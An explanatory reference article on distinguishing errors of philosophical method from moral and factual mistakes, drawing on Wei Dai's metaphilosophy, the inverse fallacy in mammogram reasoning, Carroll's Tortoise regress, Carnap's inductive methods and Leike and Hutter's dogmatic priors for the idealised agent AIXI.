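# Telling errors of philosophical method apart from moral and factual mistakes

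## What errors of method and errors of verdict are

People can go wrong by reaching a false answer or by relying on a bad method of reaching answers. Several branches of philosophy study how people should reach answers: epistemology deals with evidence and belief, decision theory with choice, and metaphilosophy with what philosophers are doing when they argue and how they ought to do it. People can often fix a false answer by looking something up, but if their method is bad, they will keep producing new false answers no matter how many of the old ones others correct.

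Some mistakes are easy to classify. A nurse who misreads a label and comes to believe that an adult can safely take eight grams of a painkiller a day, when the limit is four, has made a factual mistake about a drug. An employer who believes he may withhold the last week's wages of anyone who quits has made a moral mistake about what he owes his workers, assuming, as most people would, that withholding them is wrong. Neither need have an odd view about how to think.

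Suppose a man accepts any thesis he cannot refute on the spot. A friend walks him through Zeno's argument that a runner can never finish a race, since the runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. The man cannot find the flaw, so he believes that nobody finishes races. Later, a salesman persuades him in the same way that an investment cannot lose money. His beliefs depend on who talks to him and how much better they argue than he does, and hardly at all on what is true. Some of his beliefs will still be true, because good talkers are often right. Even a complete list of his false beliefs would therefore leave out what is wrong with how he reasons.

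### The terms

A *verdict* is an answer to a particular question, such as whether an act is wrong, whether a claim is true, or which option one should take. A *method* is a way of getting from evidence, intuitions and arguments to verdicts, and it includes the standards for what counts as evidence. A *first-order mistake* is a false verdict. The nurse's mistake is factual because it concerns the world, and the employer's is moral because it concerns what is good or right. A *metaphilosophical error* is an error about how to settle philosophical questions. "Error of method" means the same thing when the question is philosophical, but people have methods for other questions too. For example, a nurse who always doses from memory has a bad method but need not have any opinions about philosophy.

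*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a concrete list of what a method contains. It discusses a proposal to train AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning different general approaches to reasoning. The systems might differ in how much weight they put on intuitions, how they rank the virtues of a theory, how much fit with the data they would give up for simplicity, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases over intuitions about broad principles, and how they apply lessons from empirical subjects to subjects where nobody can run a test. None of these settings is an opinion about free will or abortion, but two reasoners who differ in them can read the same books and reach different opinions about both.

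*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes a common philosophical method called reflective equilibrium. A philosopher proposes a general analysis, for instance that knowledge is justified true belief, or that the right act is the one that maximises net pleasure. She then tests it on cases, including strange ones, and compares the results with her intuitions. Where they clash, she revises the analysis or gives up the intuition, and she continues until the two fit as well as she can make them. How much weight she gives her intuitions is part of her method.

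A good method does not guarantee true verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection might only make a reasoner's beliefs more consistent, in which case someone with the wrong starting points could stay wrong. A bad method can also lead to true verdicts. If the man who accepts whatever he cannot refute spent his life among honest and well-informed people, most of his beliefs might be true. So a handful of verdicts, whether true or false, is not enough to judge the method that produced them.

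The phrase "error of method" covers both errors *about* method, which are false beliefs about how to reason, and errors *in* method, which are bad reasoning in practice. The credulous man makes an error about method if he would defend the principle that an unrefuted thesis deserves belief. If he would reject that principle in a seminar but still nods along when a confident speaker makes an argument he can't answer, he makes only an error in method. A person can also make an error about method without making one in method. For example, a student who claims that only strict proof can justify belief has a false theory of reasoning, but she reasons well when she takes an umbrella because the forecast is for rain.

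### Where the worry about AI comes from

Much of the recent interest in metaphilosophical error comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how he came to the subject. He began with science and moved to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, which seemed to explain why science works. He next turned to decision theory, which seemed to explain where probabilities come from, and finally to metaphilosophy, because decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy.

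His fullest account of the subject, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established methodology. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* starts from much the same idea, "the study of confusing questions". If this is right, it partly explains why errors of method are especially hard to pin down in philosophy. When a child gets a long division wrong, the teacher can tell whether the child slipped or learned the wrong procedure. The teacher can do this because everyone agrees on the procedure, whereas in philosophy people also dispute the procedure.

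Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is correct. An onlooker may know that the machine will solve the problem and still have no idea whether its current answer is the final one. In philosophy, as Dai sees it, new arguments keep arriving, people keep changing their minds, and nothing signals when they have got it right. It would follow that a reasoner with a bad method gets no signal either.

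The connection to AI starts with Dai's view that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste most of what the future could hold. Carlsmith thinks many philosophical mistakes would do much less damage than that. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai had already set out what the builders of such a system could do about open philosophical problems.

The builders could solve the philosophical problems themselves and write the solutions into the machine, an approach Dai calls normative AI. They would be supplying the machine with verdicts. This is hard because human philosophers make slow progress, and because the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the system might meet.

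An AI's builders could instead supply a method for answering philosophical questions. A *black-box metaphilosophical AI* would draw on the minds of one or more human philosophers, and its builders would not need to understand what those philosophers are doing. A *white-box metaphilosophical AI* would run an explicit account of philosophy that its builders understood well enough to write as an algorithm.

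The two designs are open to different mistakes. The builders of a black box need no theory of philosophical method, so they cannot build a false one into it. But the machine would inherit any errors in method that its philosophers make, and Dai's general complaint is that people cannot easily test or debug what they do not understand. He also thought such designs would need superhuman power before they could do any philosophy, which would rule out a safe trial. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the box holds only people and that engineers could test it in the ordinary way once they can emulate human brains on computers. Dai thought cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before faithful emulations. If the builders of a white box hold a false belief about method, the machine would reason according to it, but people could read the machine's account of method and argue with it. Dai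 called this perhaps the most promising approach, because few people had tried it and so there was no strong evidence that it was superhumanly hard, but he did not see much reason for optimism about it either.

By 2019 Dai was considering a version of copying closer to how developers build AI now: training a system on the observable behaviour of philosophers. To show what this might miss, he split philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and they change inwardly in response to what they hear. No one else can see that inner change, but it affects what they propose and how they evaluate. Dai thought a machine might learn to evaluate fairly well, but he saw too little data to train it to propose, and the inner change leaves no direct record to train on. Language models have since learned from far more text than anyone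 used in 2019, so the shortage of data may matter less now, but the problem with the inner change does not depend on the amount of text.

Such a copy could go wrong without anyone noticing. A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophy and checking them against fresh human reasoning and against one another. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody would think to test for them.

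In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai told the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that one promising way to protect people's values from corruption was to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. A person whose only test of an argument is whether he can answer it, like the credulous man at the start of this section, cannot make that distinction.

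All this assumes that there is a right way to do philosophy. Dai hopes for a breakthrough that shows what is "actually the right way" to reflect on topics like values, and that is convincing enough to persuade everyone. But when a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no right preferences, Dai called that "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. Carlsmith is sympathetic to a similar view of ethics, in which people may care about a way of extending their concepts because it is theirs, not because it is objectively correct. On that view, a metaphilosophical error would be an error only in the weaker sense of departing from the way of reasoning that a person or group would endorse on reflection.

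The matter is still open. In 2026 Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai. They discussed, among other things, whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

### Four questions to ask of an error

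Asking the same four questions of each case helps to sort the harder ones. The questions are original to this reference, not taken from Dai or any established test in philosophy, and they do not add up to a score.

1. Does the error work as a premise or as a rule? A premise is something a person reasons *from*, and a rule is what takes her from premises to a conclusion.
2. How many other verdicts change if it is corrected?
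3. Could evidence expose it by the reasoner's own standards?
4. Would correcting verdicts one at a time remove it?

| | The painkiller dose | The unpaid wages | Accepting what one cannot refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or rule? | Premise | Premise | Rule |
| Other verdicts that change | A few, about this drug | Some, about pay and similar debts | Any that he reached this way may change |
| Exposed by own standards? | Yes, she trusts labels | Probably | Sometimes |
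| Removed one verdict at a time? | Yes | Yes, if the belief stands alone | No |

The employer's column is less straightforward than the nurse's because no instrument measures what he owes. But he would surely protest if a client refused to pay him for finished work, and if he thinks that like cases deserve like treatment, that comparison is enough to show him his mistake. If he holds his belief because he thinks that whatever a contract allows is permissible, though, talking him out of this one verdict leaves that principle in place, and he will use it to defend something else.

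The credulous man fails on the fourth question. His friend can explain what is wrong with Zeno's argument, and then with the salesman's, and he will still believe the next good talker. He does better than one might expect on the third. Two skilled speakers on opposite sides of an issue will leave him with a contradiction, which should bother him if he cares about consistency. Someone can also give him an argument against the habit itself, and if he cannot answer it on the spot, by that same habit he must accept it. He may then believe, correctly, that the habit is bad and still keep it. Other bad methods can't be corrected in these ways. A man who counts only his own first impressions as evidence will conclude, when a study contradicts them, that the study is wrong.

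### Why priors, decision theories and utilitarianism are hard

In the easy cases, each error is only an error of method or only an error of verdict. Other cases are harder because the same thing can be both a claim and a method. Someone can state a *prior*, the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before considering a given body of evidence, as a claim, such as that a certain disease is very rare. She also uses it whenever she decides how far a test result should change her view. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, is a claim about what makes acts right. A utilitarian can also use it to work out what to think about lying, eating meat or giving to charity, and to overrule conflicting intuitions. A decision theory is a claim about what makes a choice rational, and people who apply it also use it to choose.

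Dai has described decision theory both as a source of verdicts and as a method. In 2013 he counted it among the subjects with open problems that an AI would need solutions to, which makes it a source of future verdicts. In 2019 he used it as an example of philosophers solving a problem one level up, so that they need not treat each decision as a new philosophical puzzle, which makes it a method. Both descriptions are fair, because a decision theory is a verdict when a philosopher argues for it and a method when someone uses it to make choices. Often the same person does both. So when a decision theorist makes a choice that looks mad, the fault could lie in the theory, in how she came to accept it, or in how she applied it this time. A critic may go further and object that methods are just more claims.

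Carlsmith finds the same difficulty with concepts. Suppose two people condemn cruelty, and after long reflection one of them accepts medical experiments on pigs and the other does not. They may have meant slightly different things by "cruelty" all along, or they may have meant the same thing but have different ways of extending the concept to a case it did not clearly cover. Carlsmith thinks it is not always clear which has happened, and that it can be both.

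## A wrong rule of inference or a false premise

Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 90% of the cancers but also comes back positive for 9% of the healthy women. If a woman tests positive, what is the chance that she has cancer?

The easiest way to answer is to count. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 test positive as well. That makes 98 positive results, nine of them from women with cancer, so the chance is 9/98, or about 9%. Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same answer (the bar means "given"):

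P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer put this question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer 2011) reports that 60% of them said the chance was between 80% and 90%. Another 19% said 1%, which is the figure for women who have not yet been tested.

### One answer, two diagnoses

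Imagine two doctors, Ames and Boyd, who know how accurate the test is but have to rely on their own beliefs about how common the cancer is. Both say that a woman who tests positive has about a 90% chance of having it.

Ames got his answer by treating the chance of a positive result given cancer as the chance of cancer given a positive result, which psychologists call the *inverse fallacy*. He would do the same with any other test, so his rule of inference is wrong. Boyd reasons exactly as Bayes's theorem requires, but she starts from a false premise about how common the disease is (its *base rate*). She believes that half of the women in the programme have cancer. If that were true, the answer would be 0.45/0.495, or about 91%.

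We can't tell the difference from their answers to this one question, but we can from their answers to a second. Suppose doctors use the same test in a population where exactly one woman in 1,000 has the disease, and they know nothing else about the woman who tests positive. Boyd now says about 1%, which is correct. Ames says 90% again, because his rule ignores the base rate.

A third doctor, Cole, uses the false positive rate but ignores the base rate and compares 90% with 9%. That gives 0.90/0.99, or about 91%, the same answer he would get by assuming a base rate of 50%. But he doesn't believe that half the women are ill, and he ignores the real figure when someone tells him what it is. One can distinguish him from Ames by changing the false positive rate, say to 45%.

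| | Ames | Cole | Boyd | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate not given (in fact 1%), 9% false positives | 90% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Base rate given as 1 in 1,000, 9% false positives | 90% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Base rate given as 1 in 1,000, 45% false positives | 90% | 67% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Psychologists have proposed both Ames's rule and Cole's to explain how people answer. Mandel (2014) compares them in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, using an older version of the problem in which the test detects 80% of cancers and gives 9.6% false positives. Ames's rule would give 80% and Cole's 89%. Most of the physicians given this version said 70–80%, so Ames's rule, the inverse fallacy, fits better.

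Boyd's mistake is less likely to explain what the gynaecologists did, since Gigerenzer had told them that the base rate was 1%. It is still possible, though, because, as Mandel points out, the base rate in the question need not be the probability that a person starts from. A doctor who pictures a patient with a strong family history of the disease should start higher than 1%. This is why the second question has to say that nothing else is known. Mandel also complains that the usual experiments ask only for a final answer, not for what people believed beforehand, so they cannot show how anyone's beliefs change.

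Pooling many people's answers does not solve the problem either. Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023), in *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, tested candidate rules on more than 10,000 answers that 4,188 people had given to 106 problems of this type. Bayes's rule and five wrong rules together accounted for 64% of the answers. In the model that best fitted the pooled data, everybody weighs the figures and adds them up, but this model failed to predict any single person's answers. So a researcher who wants to know someone's rule has to look at that person's answers to several questions. Even then there may be no rule to find, since more than a third of the answers matched none of the six.

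### Which error the reasoner could find alone

A bad rule can be easier to expose than a false premise. In *The inverse fallacy*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) gave 45 people a series of problems and asked them each time for the probability that the hypothesis was true given the evidence, and the probability that it was false. The two should add up to 100%, but often they did not, and the inverse fallacy predicted how far off the totals would be.

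Ames would fail this test. With the original figures, he would say that a woman with a positive result has a 90% chance of having cancer and a 9% chance of not having it. These add up to 99%, so he might never notice the mistake. With 45% false positives, though, his answers would add up to 135%, and he could see that something was wrong without any medical data. Boyd's answers always add up to 100%, so checking them against each other would not reveal her mistake, but checking a cancer register would correct it. Cole's answers also add up to 100%, so not every bad rule produces a contradiction.

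Why did Boyd think that half the women had cancer? If she misremembered a figure, she made an ordinary factual mistake. But if she calls anything fifty-fifty when she doesn't know how common it is, her false premise came from a bad rule for choosing priors, and she will make the same mistake about the next disease even after someone corrects her about breast cancer. The second question shows that she handles the test result properly, but not where she got her starting point.

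### Why a rule can't always be one more premise

A critic could object that Ames, too, has only a false premise. He reasons as if he believed that the chance of disease after a positive result equals the test's detection rate. If we add that claim to his premises, his inference to 90% is valid. If we could do this with every rule, there would be no bad rules, only false premises, some of them very general.

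Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows why we can't do it with every rule. Carroll, who was a logician as well as a writer for children, has the Tortoise take a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

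The Tortoise describes two kinds of reader who would not accept the conclusion Z. The first agrees that Z follows from the premises A and B but does not accept that A and B are true. The second accepts A and B but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing link, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds C to the premises in his notebook, expecting the Tortoise to accept Z. But the Tortoise points out that someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and now wants to see E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator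 passes by some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million to go.

Achilles keeps supplying sentences, and the Tortoise believes every one of them but never infers Z from them. Adding another sentence cannot replace that inference. So anyone who draws a conclusion must at some point infer it from the premises without first adding a premise that the inference is allowed.

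Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, makes the point about *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". He holds that being disposed to reason this way is a different state of mind from believing that such reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood, and that this is at least part of the moral of Carroll's story. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to Carroll in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew immediate responses. Philosophers now treat the dialogue as a classic.

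Philosophers are also still arguing about a later, related problem, Saul Kripke's "adoption problem". *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (Boghossian and Wright 2024) discusses it. Suppose that a man never infers anything about a particular case from a general statement. We tell him that whatever is true of everything is true of each thing, and he believes us. This doesn't help him, because what we told him is itself a general statement, and to use it he would have to apply it to a particular case. If that is right, there are rules that nobody can learn just by coming to believe they are correct.

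The regress shows that premises and rules play different roles in reasoning, but not which contents have to play which role. Ames might believe the sentence about detection rates and apply it to each test by modus ponens. Or he might never have thought it and simply answer with the detection rate whenever someone asks. His answers would be the same either way. Carroll's argument requires only that *some* rule remains in use without being a premise, and if Ames believes the sentence, modus ponens is that rule. So we can't use the regress to determine whether a prior or a moral theory is a premise or a rule in someone's thinking; we have to look at the person. Suppose we persuade Ames that the sentence is false. If he stops answering 90%, he was using it as a premise. If he still answers 90% to the next question, he has a habit that the sentence merely describes.

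The regress also doesn't show which rules are good. A Tortoise might accept "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" but refuse to conclude that it rained. Achilles could keep adding premises to persuade it, just as he could with a good rule, but this Tortoise would be right to refuse, because someone might have washed the street.

### Justifying a rule by using it

If we have to use some rules of inference without a premise that supports them, what makes it reasonable to follow them? The obvious defence of modus ponens uses the definition of "if". Suppose that "P" and "if P, then Q" are both true. By the definition, if both are true, then "Q" is true. So "Q" is true. But the last step itself uses modus ponens. Boghossian calls such an argument *rule-circular* because it uses the rule it defends. It differs from a grossly circular argument, which includes its conclusion among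 its premises. He thinks that W. V. Quine's proposal to test logic against experience, like any other theory, has the same problem, because people need logic to compare the theories. Declaring modus ponens unjustified does not solve the problem either, because every conclusion that rests on deduction would then be unjustified, including the conclusion that modus ponens is unjustified.

Rule-circular arguments are problematic because bad rules can have them too. Take a rule that lets us infer "all snow is white" from any claim. To defend it, assume any claim P. By the rule, all snow is white. So if P, then all snow is white. P could have been any claim, so the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Each step is acceptable to someone who already follows the rule.

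The philosopher Susan Haack had made this objection in the 1970s with a rule she named *modus morons*, which infers "A" from "B" and "if A, then B". With this rule, we could infer from a wet street that it has rained. Varzi, reviewing a later collection of her essays, sets out how someone could defend the rule in the same style as modus ponens. Suppose that "B" and "if A, then B" are both true. Let X be the claim that if "B" is true, then "if A, then B" is true. X follows from what we supposed. By the definition of "if", X also holds if "A" is true. So "A" is true. The last step infers "A is true" from "X" and "if A is true, then X", which is modus morons again. We can't reject the argument by calling this step invalid, because the validity of such steps is the question at issue.

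Ames's rule, too, becomes modus morons when a test catches every case. He would infer "she has cancer" from "if she has cancer, the test is positive" and "the test is positive". He could also defend the rule by using it. If the rule were sound, experienced colleagues would very probably use it. They do use it, so it is very probably sound. He would again be mistaking the chance of the evidence given the hypothesis for the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence.

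Boghossian answers that a rule-circular argument can justify belief in a rule, but only if following the rule is part of what gives a word its meaning. Someone who never inferred "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" (modus ponens) would not mean by "if" what other people mean. She could not wonder whether modus ponens is valid, because she would lack a concept the question requires. So people may follow modus ponens before they have any argument for it, and may then use it in arguing for it. The rule about snow doesn't qualify, because "all" and "snow" mean what they do without it. On Boghossian's account no invalid rule can qualify, since a word that gets its meaning from a rule must mean something that makes the rule valid.

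This separates good rules from bad ones, but Boghossian admits that nobody has yet given a definitive account of which rules fix the meanings of words. He also accepts that the argument has no force against someone who really doubts modus ponens, because that person will notice that it uses modus ponens. But he thinks a person can have a good reason for a belief without being able to use it to convince a determined sceptic. Michael Dummett had earlier made a related reply, that such arguments are meant to explain a rule to people who already accept it. According to Varzi, Haack answers that people who accept a rule still need to be persuaded that it is justified, since otherwise any belief that everyone shared would count as justified. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that justifications have to stop somewhere, but do not think this excuses philosophers from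 explaining why the stopping point is a good one.

Philosophers have argued over modus morons for decades. *Deviant Rules*, by Sascha Bloch and three co-authors, uses formal logic to argue that modus morons is not on a par with modus ponens. In *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack replies that she never thought it was a good rule, which is why she gave it that name. Her objection requires only that someone who followed modus morons could defend it the way others defend modus ponens and find nothing wrong with the defence. Boghossian's condition explains why that person would be mistaken, but they would have to apply the condition with the same faulty reasoning. So if a rule passes a test that relies on that same rule, the result alone is very little evidence for it.

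Most bad rules are not basic in this way, and they conflict with other rules that the same people follow. Boghossian imagines arguing with a man who believes that a spaceship is following a comet and will come down to fetch him. The man might not know that there is no evidence for this belief. He might accept the same standards of evidence as everyone else but apply them badly. Or his most basic standards might be different. Argument may get nowhere in the last case, but in the first two he has reason, by his own standards, to listen.

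Ames is like the man who applies shared standards badly. He can count, and he knows that 98 women with positive results can't include more than 10 with cancer if only 10 have it. Gigerenzer relied on this when he taught the gynaecologists to turn the percentages into numbers of women, and by the end of one session 87% of them could work out the answer. He didn't need to convince them of a new theory of probability, and if he had only told them the answer was 9%, they would have had nothing to use on the next test.

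## Adopting a prior

Boyd, the doctor who thought that half the women had cancer, started from a bad prior. How firmly she holds that figure also matters. If she revises it quickly as results come in, she will correct it within a few hundred patients, but if she hardly revises it, she will still be misjudging the disease when she retires. Both the bad starting figure and the slow revision can come from the same prior, even though the first looks like a false opinion and the second like a bad way of learning.

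The mammogram calculation was one use of Bayes's rule. In general, a reasoner who learns some evidence E replaces her probability for a hypothesis H with

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

To compare two hypotheses, it is easier to use odds:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better H₁ predicted the evidence than H₂ did, and the second is the odds she started with. She can use Bayes's rule to get from old odds to new ones but not to choose her starting odds, so two people can follow it perfectly, see the same evidence and still disagree.

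### Carnap's continuum of inductive methods

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote down a whole family of ways to learn from experience. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back before drawing the next. The balls come in k colours, and r of the first n draws are red. In Carnap's family, the predicted chance that the next ball is red is

(r + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ (lambda) sets how stubborn the reasoner is. She reasons as if she had seen λ imaginary draws, divided equally among the colours, before the real ones began. Suppose there are two colours and nine of ten draws are red. With λ = 2, her probability for red is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. With λ = 200, it is (9 + 100)/(10 + 200), or 0.52.

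| λ | 9 reds in 10 draws | 900 reds in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reasoner with λ = 200 needs a thousand draws to give the observed frequency as much weight as the reasoner with λ = 2 gives it after ten. The one with infinite λ never learns from the draws. At the other extreme, a reasoner with λ = 0 copies the observed frequency, so after a single red ball she is certain that the next will be red.

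Carnap called these *methods*, and Huttegger (2016) likewise describes such a formula as expressing "a mode of learning from experience". In 1950 Carnap proposed a much narrower system that treated all the colours as equally probable at the start and fixed how fast the reasoner learns. For two colours, this system is equivalent to setting λ = 2. He introduced the adjustable λ in a later book.

### The same numbers as an opinion about the urn

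Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that lets us describe Carnap's reasoners in another way. Suppose a reasoner thinks the order of the draws is irrelevant, so that any two sequences of the same length, however long, are equally probable if they contain the same number of reds. Then her forecasts match those of someone who thinks the urn contains some fixed but unknown proportion of red balls, spreads her probability over the possible proportions, and updates by Bayes's rule.

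For two colours, Carnap's formula corresponds to giving each proportion p a weight in line with

p^(λ/2 − 1) × (1 − p)^(λ/2 − 1)

With λ = 2 both exponents are zero, so every proportion is equally likely. With λ = 200 the reasoner is about 95% sure that between 43% and 57% of the balls are red. With infinite λ she is certain that exactly half are. As λ approaches zero, she becomes nearly certain that all the balls are the same colour, so one draw makes her nearly certain of the colour of the rest.

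We can describe someone who answers 0.52 after nine reds in ten draws as a slow learner, or as someone who was already fairly sure that the urn was close to even. If she has visited the factory and seen workers fill the urns half and half, give or take a few balls, 0.52 is a sensible answer and 0.83 is too hasty. Both descriptions produce the same forecast after every series of draws, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether her prior is an opinion or a method.

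We can learn more from the λ she uses for other things. She has an opinion about the factory if she uses λ = 200 for its urns and a much smaller λ elsewhere, but a habit of learning slowly if she also uses 200 for diseases and politicians' promises. A critic could call this habit a very general opinion that most things are close to fifty-fifty. But someone who held that as an ordinary opinion would give it up after a hundred urns that were each nearly all one colour. If she starts the next urn with λ = 200 again, then either it was never an opinion about urns in general or it is one that no urn can change.

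### When evidence removes the error

Given enough draws, any finite λ stops mattering. *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in QuantEcon's online course on quantitative economics, describes two people who watch the same coin being flipped. Before the first flip, the sceptic gives heads a chance of 1/9 and the optimist gives it 8/9. After n flips, their forecasts for the next one differ by 7/(n + 9), which is 0.78 at the start and about 0.01 after 600 flips.

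David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. If the sceptic gives probability zero to everything the optimist does, then the sceptic should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will eventually agree. If the reverse also holds, the optimist should be certain of it too. This answers a common complaint about Bayes's rule, that people who start from different priors need never agree.

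But each person's certainty that they will agree is only as reliable as that person's own prior, and two people can agree on something false. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement can take. QuantEcon measures their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, including events that depend on the entire series of flips. In one simulated run with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, this gap fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips, so the two could still disagree a good deal about the long run when they almost agreed about the next flip.

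A prior that gives something probability zero is much worse, because Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time. No number of flips will change either person's mind. The reasoner with infinite λ has the same problem, whereas someone with a λ of one million will learn the truth given enough evidence.

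Evidence can also fail to correct a reasoner when the truth is not among the possibilities she considers. Suppose the balls always alternate between red and white. Every reasoner in Carnap's family treats the order of the draws as irrelevant, so even with λ = 2 and after a thousand draws, she gives the next ball about a one-half chance of being red, although the pattern is easy to see after ten.

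In another example, an urn's balls are half red and half white, but a woman is sure that either 80% or 20% of them are red, and she thinks the two equally likely. Each red ball she draws multiplies her odds on 80% by four, and each white ball divides them by four. Whenever she has drawn five more reds than whites, her odds are 1,024 to 1 that the urn is 80% red. Sooner or later she will have drawn five more whites than reds, and she will be just as sure that it is 20% red. She will keep switching between these two wrong conclusions.

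*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) covers such cases in general. If the truth is among the candidates, then under suitable conditions the reasoner's probability concentrates on it. If not, her probability ends up confined to a set of candidates, possibly several, and may never settle among them. When one candidate is closest to the truth, she becomes more and more confident in it, as *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows for a very broad class of models. If the urn were 60% red, the woman would become practically certain that it was 80% red, and she would keep forecasting 80% even though 60% of the balls drawn were red.

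Bayes's rule can't give her a new candidate, because it only moves probability among the ones she started with. But she could notice that 600 reds in 1,000 draws would be practically impossible with either kind of urn, and look for a third candidate. This requires a second method that checks the results of the first. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that a learner in Berk's situation, with no candidate that is exactly right, may even benefit from updating by something other than Bayes's rule.

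The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a case where the evidence cannot help even though the truth is among the candidates. Call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we put ten green emeralds out of ten into Carnap's formula with λ = 2, the next emerald has a 92% chance of being green. If we describe the same ten as grue, the next has a 92% chance of being grue. For the first emerald examined after the date, being grue means being blue, so the two descriptions give it a 92% chance of being green and a 92% chance of being blue.

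So a reasoner has to decide which descriptions to use before she can apply the formula, and choosing a value of λ doesn't settle that. Until the date arrives, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict the same observations. The ratio that measures how well each predicted the evidence therefore stays at 1, and her odds between them don't change. Almost everyone starts with odds that heavily favour green. After the date, one emerald will be enough to decide between these two hypotheses, but Goodman could then define a new word with a later date.

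### A prior that keeps an agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even a prior which leaves nothing out is not enough to avoid these failures when an agent has to act as well as predict. They studied AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI's prior is called *universal* because it gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. AIXI updates by Bayes's rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward.

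Suppose the agent has a left lever and a right lever, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let the ordinary prior be any universal prior. A trap is an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent keeps pulling the left lever, but gives no reward ever again once the agent pulls the right one. A new prior that mixes the two, weighting the trap over the ordinary prior by 100 to 1, still gives some probability to every environment, so it is universal too.

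An agent with this *dogmatic prior* begins by pulling the left lever. The trap and the ordinary prior give the same probability to whatever happens next, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The agent calculates that pulling the right lever is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so it pulls the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. A single reward from the right lever would refute the trap, but the agent never collects that evidence. Leike and Hutter proved that one can build such a prior around any policy that a computer could follow, including very poor ones. In a task of predicting a string of zeros and ones, such a prior can keep the agent on a policy that is correct only a third of the time, while random guessing would be correct half the time.

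The agent's false beliefs are about actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that its forecasts of how well its own policy will do still converge to the truth. Anyone who compared those forecasts with the results would eventually find little wrong with them. Similarly, a man who stays in his village because he believes that everyone who leaves dies never tests that belief himself, though he can watch what happens to other people who leave.

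The dogmatic prior relies on the threat of later punishment. An agent that cares only about its next reward is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", and Leike and Hutter note that such an agent does well at prediction. They also describe an *indifference prior*, which makes an agent with a limited lifespan rate all actions as equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third prior, which stops a limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

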